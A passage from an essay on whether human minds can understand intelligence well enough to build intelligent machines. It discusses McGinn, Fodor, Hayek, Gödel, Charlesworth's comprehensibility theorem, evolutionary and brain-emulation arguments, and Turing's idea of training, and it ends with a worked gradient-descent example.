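Current AI systems make this less of a threat. They already do a good deal of intellectual work, including proving theorems. Either they do it without being conscious, or engineers produced consciousness without understanding it. A defender of closure could still say that the remaining work requires a kind of consciousness that engineers won't produce without understanding it. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, which McGinn's work on closure doesn't provide.

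McGinn doesn't even rule out conscious machines in principle, since an artefact that exactly copied a human brain would presumably be conscious. He discussed the question in the essay *Could a Machine Be Conscious?* (1987) and in "Could a Robot Get the Blues?", a chapter of *The Mysterious Flame* (1999). But he doubts that running a program is enough, and thinks we don't know which property of the brain is responsible for consciousness. On his view, engineers might one day build a conscious machine and be unable to tell that they had.

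### Nine tenths of the way

McGinn published *Limits of Intelligence* in January 2025. Much of it is about the Organians, aliens in a *Star Trek* episode who are said to be as far above humans as humans are above amoebas. McGinn doesn't believe such beings are possible. He compares reality to checkers, in which a player can only get so good. In his view, a mind that has understood everything can't become more intelligent, and he speculates that humans are "about nine tenths of the way there already".

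McGinn's guess of nine tenths describes how close people are to the upper limit of intelligence, not how many truths they know, though he bases it on how much they have learned about logic, physics, biology and so on. The guess may seem strange from a philosopher famous for saying that some things will always baffle us.

Strictly speaking, the two views are compatible. McGinn says in the essay that our problem-solving has limits, and he expects that aliens could surpass us somewhat, though not colossally. The mysteries could all be in the last tenth. But his mysteries include most of the central problems of philosophy, and aliens who had solved those would seem to have more than a modest lead. McGinn doesn't say how to measure such a lead, so it is hard to tell whether they would.

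Some of his examples also count against him. He doubts that the Organians would be much better at chess than people are, but chess programs already beat the best human players with ease. He says that there is only so much logic to know and that Mr Spock, who learned Gödel's theorem at his mother's knee, knows all of it. But Gödel's theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a computer could list leaves some truths about numbers unproved. Adding one of those truths as an axiom leaves other gaps, so in mathematics, at least, there is always something left to prove.

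Nothing in the essay suggests that the principles of intelligence are in the last tenth. McGinn wonders how much is left to know in biology. If the answer is "not much", we should be able to explain how brains do intellectual work.

### Abduction in language models

A few months before Fodor died in November 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer processes a text in layers. Each layer adjusts the representation of each word based on the words before it, giving some more weight than others. A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words, and a computer can process them very quickly. Later layers work on the results of earlier ones, so combinations of more than two words can also affect the result.

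Any word can affect how a language model treats any later one, however far apart they are. If the text mentions a wet floor, a sick cleaner and an argument with a son, the model can connect them without a specific rule for doing so. What it learned in training affects every step, so it doesn't have to search through its knowledge one fact at a time. The model is a very large collection of local operations whose result depends on the whole text, which is roughly what Pinker said was possible.

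How well models reason to the best explanation varies a lot with the task. Medical diagnosis is one of the more realistic tests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model saw a short description of the patient, then chose which questions to ask and which tests to order before naming the disease. A system built on OpenAI's o3 was right about 80 per cent of the time, while experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent.

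The doctors were generalists and could not consult colleagues or reference books as they normally would, so the comparison favors the machine. But the system did have to work out which facts were relevant, because nobody gave it a list. The doctors' low score also supports Pinker's point that individual people are worse at abduction than Fodor supposed.

In *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor* (2025), Sun and Saparov directly tested whether language models produce simple explanations. They gave the models incomplete descriptions of small imaginary worlds and asked for hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. A hypothesis scored well if it explained a lot without unnecessary assumptions. For example, assuming that a whole group is slow is better than making a separate assumption about each member. The models managed this in simple worlds but struggled in complicated ones.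 Simplicity was Fodor's own example of a global property, so this result is the most favorable to his argument.

Models can also be bad at ignoring irrelevant information. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev and colleagues added unrelated sentences to mathematical problems. One, an "interesting fact" that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. A schoolchild might find the sentence puzzling but would probably ignore it when solving the problem.

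All these studies used models that are now at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's model used Roman Sauer's technique on two very distant problems. Seeing that an idea from one area is useful in another is the sort of thing Fodor said nobody knew how to mechanise. But we can't tell from a single example how often the model finds such connections.

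Together these results are strong evidence against Fodor's pessimism about machines. Networks descended from the kind he called hopeless now do some abduction, sometimes better than experts. Their mistakes don't show that machines can't do the rest of it, because a merely unfinished technology would make mistakes too.

Fodor's first law has held up better, because it was about understanding. Researchers can inspect every number inside a language model whose weights they have, which nobody can do with a brain. They have traced how models carry out some tasks, but they still can't explain in general how a model picks out the relevant fact from everything it has learned. So Fodor may have been right that nobody had a theory of abduction, but wrong to think that intelligent machines couldn't be built without one.

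## Whether a mind can understand itself

Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn each argue that nobody has explained, or that nobody can explain, a particular thing that minds do. Another argument for closure is based only on the complexity of minds. If no mind can understand anything as complex as itself, people cannot understand the human mind. They also could not understand an equally intelligent machine if it had to be as complex as a brain.

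An intelligent machine might not have to be complex, since an aeroplane is much simpler than a bird and flies faster. But this argument would not apply to a simple machine, so to see how much the argument can show, it is worth assuming that an intelligent machine must be complex.

### The saying about the brain

According to a popular saying, if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. O'Toole (2016) looked for its origin in *Modern Adage*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The earliest printed version he found was in George Edgin Pugh's 1977 book *The Biological Origin of Human Values*. Pugh credited his father Emerson, a physicist (Today in Science History, *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes*), and added in a footnote that the remark dated from around 1938. Others credit the biologist Lyall Watson, but O'Toole found no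 such attribution before 1980. The evidence for Emerson Pugh is stronger, though the 1938 date rests on his son's memory.

The saying assumes what it ought to prove. Extra complexity makes a brain harder to understand, but it may also make the brain's owner better at understanding things. The saying is true only if this gain in ability never matches the added difficulty.

Suppose we could measure complexity with a single number, and a brain of complexity *c* could understand anything with a complexity of up to *c*/2. A brain of 100 could understand things up to 50, a brain of 200 could understand things up to 100, and no brain could understand itself. But suppose the limit is *c*²/100. Then a brain of 50 could understand things only up to 25, a brain of 100 could just understand itself, and a brain of 200 could understand something twice as complex as itself. Both rules are invented, and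 nobody knows what the real one is.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006) reports a milder version from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who speculated that our brains may fall just below the threshold for understanding our own intelligence. On the second rule, we might be a brain of 90. That limit would be bad luck, and a slightly better brain, or perhaps a person with a computer, could overcome it. Kurzweil then raises the stronger possibility that every system falls below its own threshold. In that case extra intelligence would never help, because it would always add complexity too.

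The biologist E. O. Wilson also considered whether the conscious mind might be too complicated to understand itself. In a passage quoted in *The Brain* (1998), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, he said most brain researchers find this idea unjustifiably defeatist. They may be right, but people who have spent their careers studying the brain would be inclined to believe that the mind can understand itself.

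### Hayek's classifying machines

The economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove the stronger version in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He thought minds work by classifying. To perceive something is to treat it like some things and unlike others, and to explain something is to build a model by classifying many things together. He argued that anything that classifies must be more complex than the objects it classifies. If so, the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

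His simplest example is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine has to respond differently to many lengths. This gap grows quickly with the number of properties. If an object can have or lack each of 20 properties, there are 2²⁰ possible kinds of object, or just over a million. A machine that tells them all apart needs a different response for each kind, though no object has more than 20 of the properties.

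Hayek gives a similar example of a calculating machine that can show numbers up to 999,999,999. There are 500 million pairs of different numbers that add up to that figure, and almost as many that add up to the figure below it. So the machine can do far more calculations than it can count.

The arithmetic is right, but Hayek measures complexity in an odd way. He measures an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, counting only those that matter to the machine, and the machine's complexity by the number of classes it can tell apart. By this measure, a machine that sorts eggs into small, medium and large is more complex than an egg, although a fertilised egg, which can grow into a chicken, is far more complex in any ordinary sense. Hayek proved that a classifier must distinguish more classes than any one object belongs to, but this doesn't mean that it needs more working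 parts.

A related argument is sounder. A brain with *N* possible states can have at most *N* different thoughts. Representing each of its own states with a separate thought would use up all of them, so no brain can have complete knowledge of whatever state it is in and also think about anything else.

But this leaves open whether a brain could hold a complete description of its own design, which might be short. People sometimes assume that nothing can contain a full description of itself, because the description would have to contain another description, and so on for ever. The following instruction is a counterexample:

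Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction will write out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own complete text.

Hayek limits his conclusion to explanations of detail, which he distinguishes from explanations of the principle. Physicists may know everything about how waves form on water, but they will probably never predict the shape of a wave at a particular place and moment. Similarly, he thinks, we may understand how brains work in general, but we will never be able to explain or predict exactly what a particular brain does in particular circumstances. In his book, he tried to explain the principle.

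Hayek then concedes that knowing the principle might enable people to build a machine that fully reproduced the action of the brain and could even predict what a brain would do. He admits that this sounds paradoxical, but compares it to building a calculator, whose makers don't know in advance what answers it will give. So he believed that people might build a machine equal to the brain even though the brain could never fully explain itself.

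### Gödel and the infallible reasoner

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a more rigorous result about self-knowledge. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and applies to those that include basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then it cannot prove its own consistency.

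In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems in arithmetic that it can never solve. Arthur Charlesworth sets out the reasoning in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019). Gödel assumed that a mathematician reasons entirely by the rules of some formal system and never makes a mistake. If no computer could list the system's axioms, no machine can match her. If a computer could list them, she can never prove that the system is consistent, even though its consistency is a truth of arithmetic.

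The conclusion would be important for any theory of the mind, but the argument for it fails because it assumes infallibility. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction allows you to prove anything. Suppose a system proves that it is raining and also that it is not raining. From the first statement, it can prove "it is raining or 0 = 1". Since it has also proved that it is not raining, it can conclude that 0 = 1. Such a system can prove every statement, including its own consistency, so Gödel's theorem places no limit on what it can prove.

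Actual mathematicians do make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Percy Heawood found the error eleven years later. Charlesworth points out that Turing, Einstein and Gödel all made mathematical errors in their research. He also cites psychological experiments suggesting that people reason more by imagining situations than by applying formal rules, which counts against Gödel's other assumption.

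### A game about programs that stop

Charlesworth's own theorem does not require anyone to be infallible. He published it in a logic journal in 2006, and *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) explains it to AI researchers. Roughly, if an agent A can correctly deduce certain facts about the answers given by a piece of software S, then A can also deduce that S lacks A's ability to settle halting problems.

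A halting problem is the question of whether a particular program would ever stop if it had unlimited time and memory. Many famous questions in mathematics can take this form. For example, a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, such that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, and stop if it finds them. Fermat's Last Theorem is true if and only if this program never stops, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the theorem. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle every halting problem correctly, but some programs can settle useful ones. For instance, a team coordinated by Microsoft Research in Cambridge wrote software that proves certain operating-system programs will stop.

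An agent is anything that takes in questions and may give answers, such as a person, a computer or a team of both. Mathematically, it is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers, because any question or answer can be coded as a number. If an agent answers the same question more than once, only the first answer counts.

The software S takes in the text of a program and either prints "halts", prints "does not halt" or never prints anything. It can be wrong as often as you like. For A to "correctly deduce" the relevant properties of S, A must be able to do four things:

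1. For every program, prove whether or not S gives a wrong answer about it.
2. Whenever S gives an answer, prove what that answer is.
3. Prove that anything S prints is an attempt to settle the halting problem it received.
4. Take up to three further simple steps of logic, starting from these results and a set of true statements that Charlesworth supplies as axioms.

The proofs must be formal, in a system whose theorems about arithmetic are all true. A must be right about S but can be wrong about everything else.

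Charlesworth explains the idea behind the proof with a game. Two players, A and S, receive the same program and have to say whether it halts. A wins by being right when S is wrong. A also wins by giving the right answer and proving both that it is right and that S will not give it.

There is always a program that S cannot get right, which Charlesworth calls CheckMate. It contains a copy of S, uses it to compute what S would print about CheckMate, and then does the opposite.

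| What S prints about CheckMate | What CheckMate does | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | Runs for ever | Does not halt |
| "Does not halt" | Stops | Halts |
| Nothing | Waits for ever | Does not halt |

S fails in every row, whether or not anyone understands it. To win the game, A has to know which row is the true one, and understanding S helps A find out. First, A proves whether S gives a wrong answer about CheckMate. If it does, A works out what that answer is, and the opposite must be right. If it doesn't, S must give no answer, since it can't give a right one. CheckMate then waits for ever, so the right answer is "does not halt". Either way, A gets CheckMate right and can prove that S does not.

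Suppose S runs any program it receives for a million steps, prints "halts" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise never prints anything. CheckMate starts by running its copy of S, which starts running CheckMate. Running a program for a million steps takes S at least a million steps, so CheckMate does not get past this first stage before the limit is reached. S therefore prints nothing, and CheckMate runs for ever. A programmer who understands S can work out that CheckMate never halts, although S cannot report it.

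Charlesworth warns that this informal argument is not a proof, because it depends on a loose idea of what people can correctly prove, and loose arguments about self-reference can easily lead to paradoxes. The real proof relies on the supplied axioms for the delicate steps. One axiom is, in effect, that if S only ever tries to settle halting problems and gives no wrong answer about CheckMate, then CheckMate never halts. A can prove the first condition using the third ability on the list. When S gives no wrong answer, A can prove the second condition using the first ability. The conclusion then follows in two simple steps of logic.

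### Software equal to its makers

Suppose engineers build an S that can settle every halting problem they can settle. By the theorem, they cannot have all four abilities with respect to S. If they had all four, they could find a program whose halting problem they can settle and S cannot.

Charlesworth turns this into a limit on understanding by adapting the computer scientist Donald Knuth's view that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. In Charlesworth's version, fully understanding a natural phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it.

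He applies this to a mind that tries to understand itself. If no program can simulate the mind, the mind fails Knuth's test immediately. If a program can simulate it, that program is as good at halting problems as the mind is, so the mind cannot make all the necessary deductions about the program. Either way, the mind cannot fully understand itself. This conclusion depends on Knuth's test, and in the 2014 paper Charlesworth takes no position on whether Knuth is right.

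Charlesworth's 2019 paper uses a related theorem, which does not require the agent to give proofs. For any agent, either no program can exactly simulate its answers, or there is a particular halting problem that the agent cannot answer correctly. He compares the second possibility to a blind spot.

A simpler question shows how a blind spot like this can arise. Suppose someone asks Anna, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" and she may say only yes or no. If she says yes, she is wrong, because her answer was not "no". If she says no, she is also wrong, because her answer was "no". If she keeps quiet, the right answer is no, but she hasn't given it. A friend who knows Anna well may be able to answer the question about her correctly.

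Charlesworth extends the result to any finite group of people, even everyone alive. He concludes that no such group could, without outside help, fully understand an AI system that accurately simulated the group's own thinking. This seems to leave little hope of understanding a machine as intelligent as its makers.

But the comparison is with the whole group, and a machine could do the range of intellectual work that people do while being no better at it than one person. A thousand mathematicians working together can settle halting problems that none of them could settle alone, so the theorem doesn't rule out their fully understanding a machine that matches one of them. Charlesworth also counts any computer that people use to help them as part of the agent. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a group with computers could fully understand a machine that matched the same group without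 them, though the group might still fail for other reasons.

### How much a builder has to know

The theorem also sets a much higher standard than engineers normally meet. In 1980 a student could have written an S that ignores the program it is given, searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and prints "halts" if it finds one. Given a program that obviously runs for ever, S would be wrong if it printed "halts". To prove whether S ever gives a wrong answer, the student would have had to settle Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles did in a proof published in 1995. The student could have built S and explained every line of it but still lacked the first of the four abilities.

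Charlesworth says his theorem does not show that human-level AI is impossible. The theorem limits what people can prove about a system's answers, but they may be able to build the system without such proofs.

Hofstadter rejected the idea that Gödel's theorem stops us from understanding our minds. In a passage reproduced in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*, he says it is reasonable to want to understand how brains work in general, as we do car engines. He thinks this is quite different from trying to understand one brain "in every last detail", let alone one's own. According to Charlesworth, Hofstadter regards the link between Gödel's theorem and self-understanding as a metaphor.

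The car engine is a good comparison, but as Hayek's examples show, many people know roughly how a steam engine or an atomic bomb works and could not build either. An engine designer needs more than the general idea, because she has to choose the size of the cylinders and when the valves open. But she doesn't need to know the path of every molecule of fuel. A theory of intelligence detailed enough to design a machine from would fall somewhere between a rough outline and a complete prediction, and neither Hayek nor Charlesworth gives a reason to think such a theory is beyond us.

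Chess programs are an example of this middle level. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew how it searched for moves and scored positions. But they could not predict its moves in their heads. If they had been able to, they could have played as well as it did.

### The length of the design

Kurzweil argues that people could manage a theory at this middle level, even though the brain has so many parts, because the brain's design is in the genome, which is fairly small. The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters. Each is one of four chemical bases and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so it can be compressed. Kurzweil estimated the compressed size at 30 to 100 million bytes in 2006, and at about 50 million in 2010.

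Fifty million bytes of plain text is about eighty novels. An adult brain has, by common estimates, about 86 billion nerve cells and 100 trillion connections. Listing which cell is at the far end of each connection would take about 450 trillion bytes, or nine million times as much as those eighty novels. The genome is too small to contain such a list, so it must work more like a set of rules for growing a brain.

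Kurzweil's best example is the cerebellum, which helps us learn skills such as catching a ball and contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He says a few thousand bytes of the genome describe how to wire together four types of neuron. Development then repeats this pattern ten billion times, with some random variation.

He compares this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate image that comes from the formula *z*² + *c*. The calculation starts with *z* = 0 and uses each result as the next *z*. A number *c* belongs to the set if the results don't grow without limit. If *c* is 1, the results are 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on, so 1 is not in the set. If *c* is −1, they alternate between −1 and 0, so −1 is in the set. Testing every point on the plane of complex numbers this way produces the whole image.

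The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had misunderstood how brains develop, stressing that the proteins in a developing brain interact in complex ways. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post about the dispute, largely agrees with Myers and adds that the brain's design also depends on its surroundings. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language, so the brain is not finished before the environment contributes.

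The post also disputes the idea that the brain merely repeats the same few modules. Kurzweil had acknowledged that the connections between neurons also contain information, but said that they too are highly repetitive. The post argues that he dismisses the point too easily, because each copy of a module connects differently to the rest of the brain and the body, and these differences matter. It accepts that he may be roughly right about the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid that corresponds to the field of view. But it calls this the easiest case, and says that the areas responsible for abstract thought have no such simple layout.

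The objection is a good reason not to take the figure of 50 million bytes too seriously. The genome can be short because a living cell already has the machinery to read it, just as a recipe can be short because the cook already knows how to make pastry. Someone growing a brain from a written design would need to know how that machinery works, and to provide the right experiences too.

But those additions don't look impossibly large. The experiences a developing brain needs are mostly ordinary, such as seeing things, moving about and hearing people talk, and parents provide them without a detailed plan. The complete design is therefore probably much longer than the genome but much shorter than a list of every connection in an adult brain. Many people could also share the work of understanding it, so no one would have to learn it all.

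But a short design can be hard to discover. Someone who saw only a picture of the Mandelbrot set might study it for years without guessing the formula. Kurzweil and Myers agree that nobody could work out how the brain functions from the genome alone, even though we can already read every letter of it. If the brain's design depended on an idea that no human could form, we could not understand it, however short it was. But the brain's complexity is not evidence that its design depends on such an idea.

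## Whether builders need the theory

Being unable to understand the principles of intelligence would stop people from building an intelligent machine only if they had to know those principles first. Engineers have often built machines before anyone understood the principles behind them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that inventors developed aeroplanes largely by trial and error, and that this helped to motivate the theory of aerodynamics.

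But the designers of the atomic bomb needed nuclear physics before they could even have the idea. So the history of technology doesn't settle whether an intelligent machine is more like a steam engine or a bomb. That depends on whether intelligence can be produced without first having a theory of it. The three main candidates for such an indirect route are evolution, copying a brain and training.

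### Evolution managed without one

Natural selection knows nothing. Animals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring resemble their parents. Over several hundred million years this process turned creatures with a few nerve cells into creatures that do algebra. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, bases a short argument on this:

1. Human-level intelligence is a product of evolution.
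2. If evolution could produce it, people can build artificial intelligence of at least that level before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, such artificial intelligence will exist before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and "defeaters" to mean things like a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI. He believes the second step because evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. But in 2010 he thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

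Evolution produced intelligence without a theory of it, so a theory can't be necessary in every case. But evolution had a planet to work with and a very long time, which human builders don't have.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate what it would take to repeat the process on a computer. They suppose that 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, give each one the 100,000 nerve cells of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to allow for other animals. That makes 10²⁵ nerve cells. A very simple model of a nerve cell takes about 1,000 calculations for each second of its life. Fitting a billion years of evolution into a one-year run would then require

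10²⁵ × 1,000 × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations a second.

With other models of the nerve cell, their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The largest supercomputers today do about 10¹⁸ operations per second. At a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, the rate Shulman and Bostrom cite, closing a gap of nineteen powers of ten would take about 127 years.

Evolution was also very wasteful as a way to produce intelligence. Much of the selection was for other things, such as immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept appearing. An engineer could avoid a lot of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much that would save. They mention 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten as possibilities. A saving of 5 would leave the project hopeless for generations, while a saving of 25 would put it within reach of a home computer.

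### Only the winners can ask

Evolution may also have been lucky. A journalist who interviews only lottery winners can't learn the odds of winning from them, because everyone she meets will have won whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that we are in the same position. Under what they call Non-hard Intelligence, there is a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human brains, and intelligent creatures evolve on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, they evolve only by extraordinary luck, on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Either way, every creature able to wonder how likely intelligence was to evolve will find that evolution produced its ancestors, so we could only ever have observed a success. This is an observation selection effect.

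How much this weakens Chalmers's argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and see from the number on your door that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

One approach, the Self-Sampling Assumption, is to reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so you should be about 99 per cent sure of heads. Another approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption, that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails was then a hundred times as likely as heads before you looked at the door. The two factors of a hundred cancel,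 leaving even odds.

If we accept the Self-Indication Assumption, Chalmers's argument is very strong. Easy evolution would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as hard evolution would, so our existence is overwhelming evidence that it was easy. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this is a very strong conclusion to draw from almost no evidence, and that some readers may object. The same assumption would also make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we initially thought that at all possible. If we use only the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that we evolved is not, by itself, evidence of how hard it was.

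### Crows, octopuses and the age of the Earth

Other animals provide further evidence, though, because the selection effect only guarantees that we will find every necessary step towards intelligence among our own ancestors. If one of those steps also evolved separately in animals that are not our ancestors, it was probably not a fluke.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants, which split from us about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes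 in some respects.

Shulman and Bostrom qualify this argument. Crows may be clever in a way that can't be built upon, just as a program can play superb chess and be useless for anything else. The wormlike ancestor may already have had some rare, lucky feature that all its descendants inherited. Similarly, eyes seem to have evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that go back to a common ancestor. And no other living animal has reached human-level intelligence, so the last step might be the hard one, though humans have wiped out their closest competitors, which weakens this evidence.

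In slides on the same subject, Shulman reduces this to three options: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step between a crow or chimpanzee and a human, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

The timing of human evolution suggests that intelligence probably required only a few "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the hard steps happen in time, they are scattered roughly at random over the habitable period, so the chance that all *n* fall within the first four fifths of it is 0.8ⁿ. Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, the chance of appearing that early is 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, which is the figure Shulman and Bostrom report. With a hundred, it is about two in ten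 billion. On this model, there has almost certainly been no more than one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

They conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without destroying it. That seems a fair verdict on Chalmers's second step. His first is unaffected, because evolution had no theory, however lucky it was. If evolution did need extraordinary luck, we couldn't count on repeating it, but we would still have the brain it produced and could try to copy that.

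### Copying a brain

Builders might be able to copy a brain without knowing the principles that make brains intelligent, much as someone who can't read Finnish can photocopy a page of it. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it by simulating its parts closely enough, and that the emulation would behave intelligently. The builders would still need an enormous number of facts about the brain they were copying.

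Someone who built an intelligent machine by copying a brain would still need some theory, because they would have to know which details matter, such as whether they could ignore the exact shape of each nerve cell. But this calls for a theory of nerve cells, which is much more modest than a theory of intelligence.

Computing power may not be the main obstacle. Based on Shulman and Bostrom's figures, simulating a human brain's 86 billion nerve cells would take about 10¹⁴ calculations a second with a very simple model of each cell, and about 10¹⁷ with an electrically realistic one. Today's largest computers could do either. More detailed models would need a thousand or ten thousand times as much computing power as the electrically realistic one, which is more than those computers have.

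The facts about the brain are much harder to get. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells, but simulations still don't reproduce everything the worm does. The wiring doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes as the animal learns. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 nerve cells and 50 million connections. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the wiring in a simple simulation, which correctly predicted some of the nerve cells involved in tasting sugar and starting to feed. In 2025 another project, MICrONS, mapped about 500 million connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which is less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

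This is real progress, but it is a long way from a copy of any mammal's brain. Researchers mostly lack measurements, and nobody has identified a concept they can't form, so this limit is contingent.

Copying has one drawback that a defender of closure might point to. Chalmers notes that it is not an extendible method, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it any cleverer. Someone who could copy brains without understanding them would be stuck at about the human level, at least at first, but that level is enough for machine intelligence.

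### Turing's ignorant teacher

Engineers train their systems instead of taking either of these routes, and the idea of training is as old as the field. Turing (1950) predicted that people would talk of machines thinking, and also considered how to make such a machine. He guessed that the program might need about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand a day, so sixty people might finish it in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He thought a quicker method was desirable.

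Turing suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it. The first attempt would probably fail, so the experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep those that learned well. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will help.

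Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In ordinary computing, by contrast, he said the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. So in 1950 he already expected people to build intelligent machines without understanding them in detail, and he didn't treat this as an objection.

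Turing worried that teaching by reward and punishment would be slow. If the teacher can communicate in no other way, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, and was hit for each mistake, would be hit many times before learning it. The modern method largely avoids this problem by calculating a separate correction for every adjustable part of the machine.

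### How training changes a weight

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in some numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function and repeats the process in the next layer. The weights determine what the network does. At the start they are random, and so is its output. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The network produces an output for an example from the data.
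2. An error measure compares this with the right answer and gives a single number, which is larger the worse the output is.
3. The computer calculates the gradient, which is how fast the error would change if each weight went up slightly.
4. It moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

A network with only one weight is enough to show how this works. Say a taxi charges $3 a mile, and the network has to learn to predict fares. It multiplies the number of miles by its weight, *w*, which starts at 1. The first example is a 2-mile trip that cost $6.

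The network predicts 2*w*, or $2. If the error measure is the square of the difference, the error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient of (2*w* − 6)² is 4(2*w* − 6), which is −16 when *w* is 1. It is negative, so raising *w* will reduce the error. How far to move depends on a number that the engineer chooses, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is

1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6.

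Here is what happens if the computer keeps going with the same example:

| Updates so far | Weight | Prediction | Error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $2.00 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | $5.20 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | $5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 2.984 | $5.97 | 0.001 | −0.128 |

The weight approaches 3, the price per mile. The engineer chose a calculation that could represent the price, but nobody entered the price itself.

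A large language model has billions of weights or more, but the computer updates them in the same basic way. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word (or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The error is commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a probability of 1 per cent gives an error of 4.6 and 50 per cent gives 0.7. In later stages, engineers reward the model for outputs such as correct solutions to mathematical problems.

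Builders choose the network's design, the data, the error measure and the rule for updating the weights. They can make these choices without knowing how anyone judges which explanation is simplest, or how the woman with the wet kitchen floor thought of her son. If a trained model can do such things, it is because the updates produced weights that make them possible.

### The theory that builders have

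Builders know a good deal about optimisation, the mathematics of making an error small. In the taxi example, they can use it to work out that the learning rate must be below 0.25. With a rate of 0.3, the first update takes the weight from 1 to 5.8, well past 3, and the error rises from 16 to about 31. After the next update it is about 61, and it keeps growing.

The limit depends on how sharply the error curves, and here the curvature is 8. For a simple bowl-shaped error, training is stable if the curvature is less than 2 divided by the learning rate. In real networks, the curvature changes as the weights change. Simon and colleagues describe the surprising result that, in simple forms of training, the curvature tends to rise to about this limit and then hover there. Theorists have since worked out much of how the learning rate produces this behaviour, but they still don't know why the curvature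 rises in the first place.

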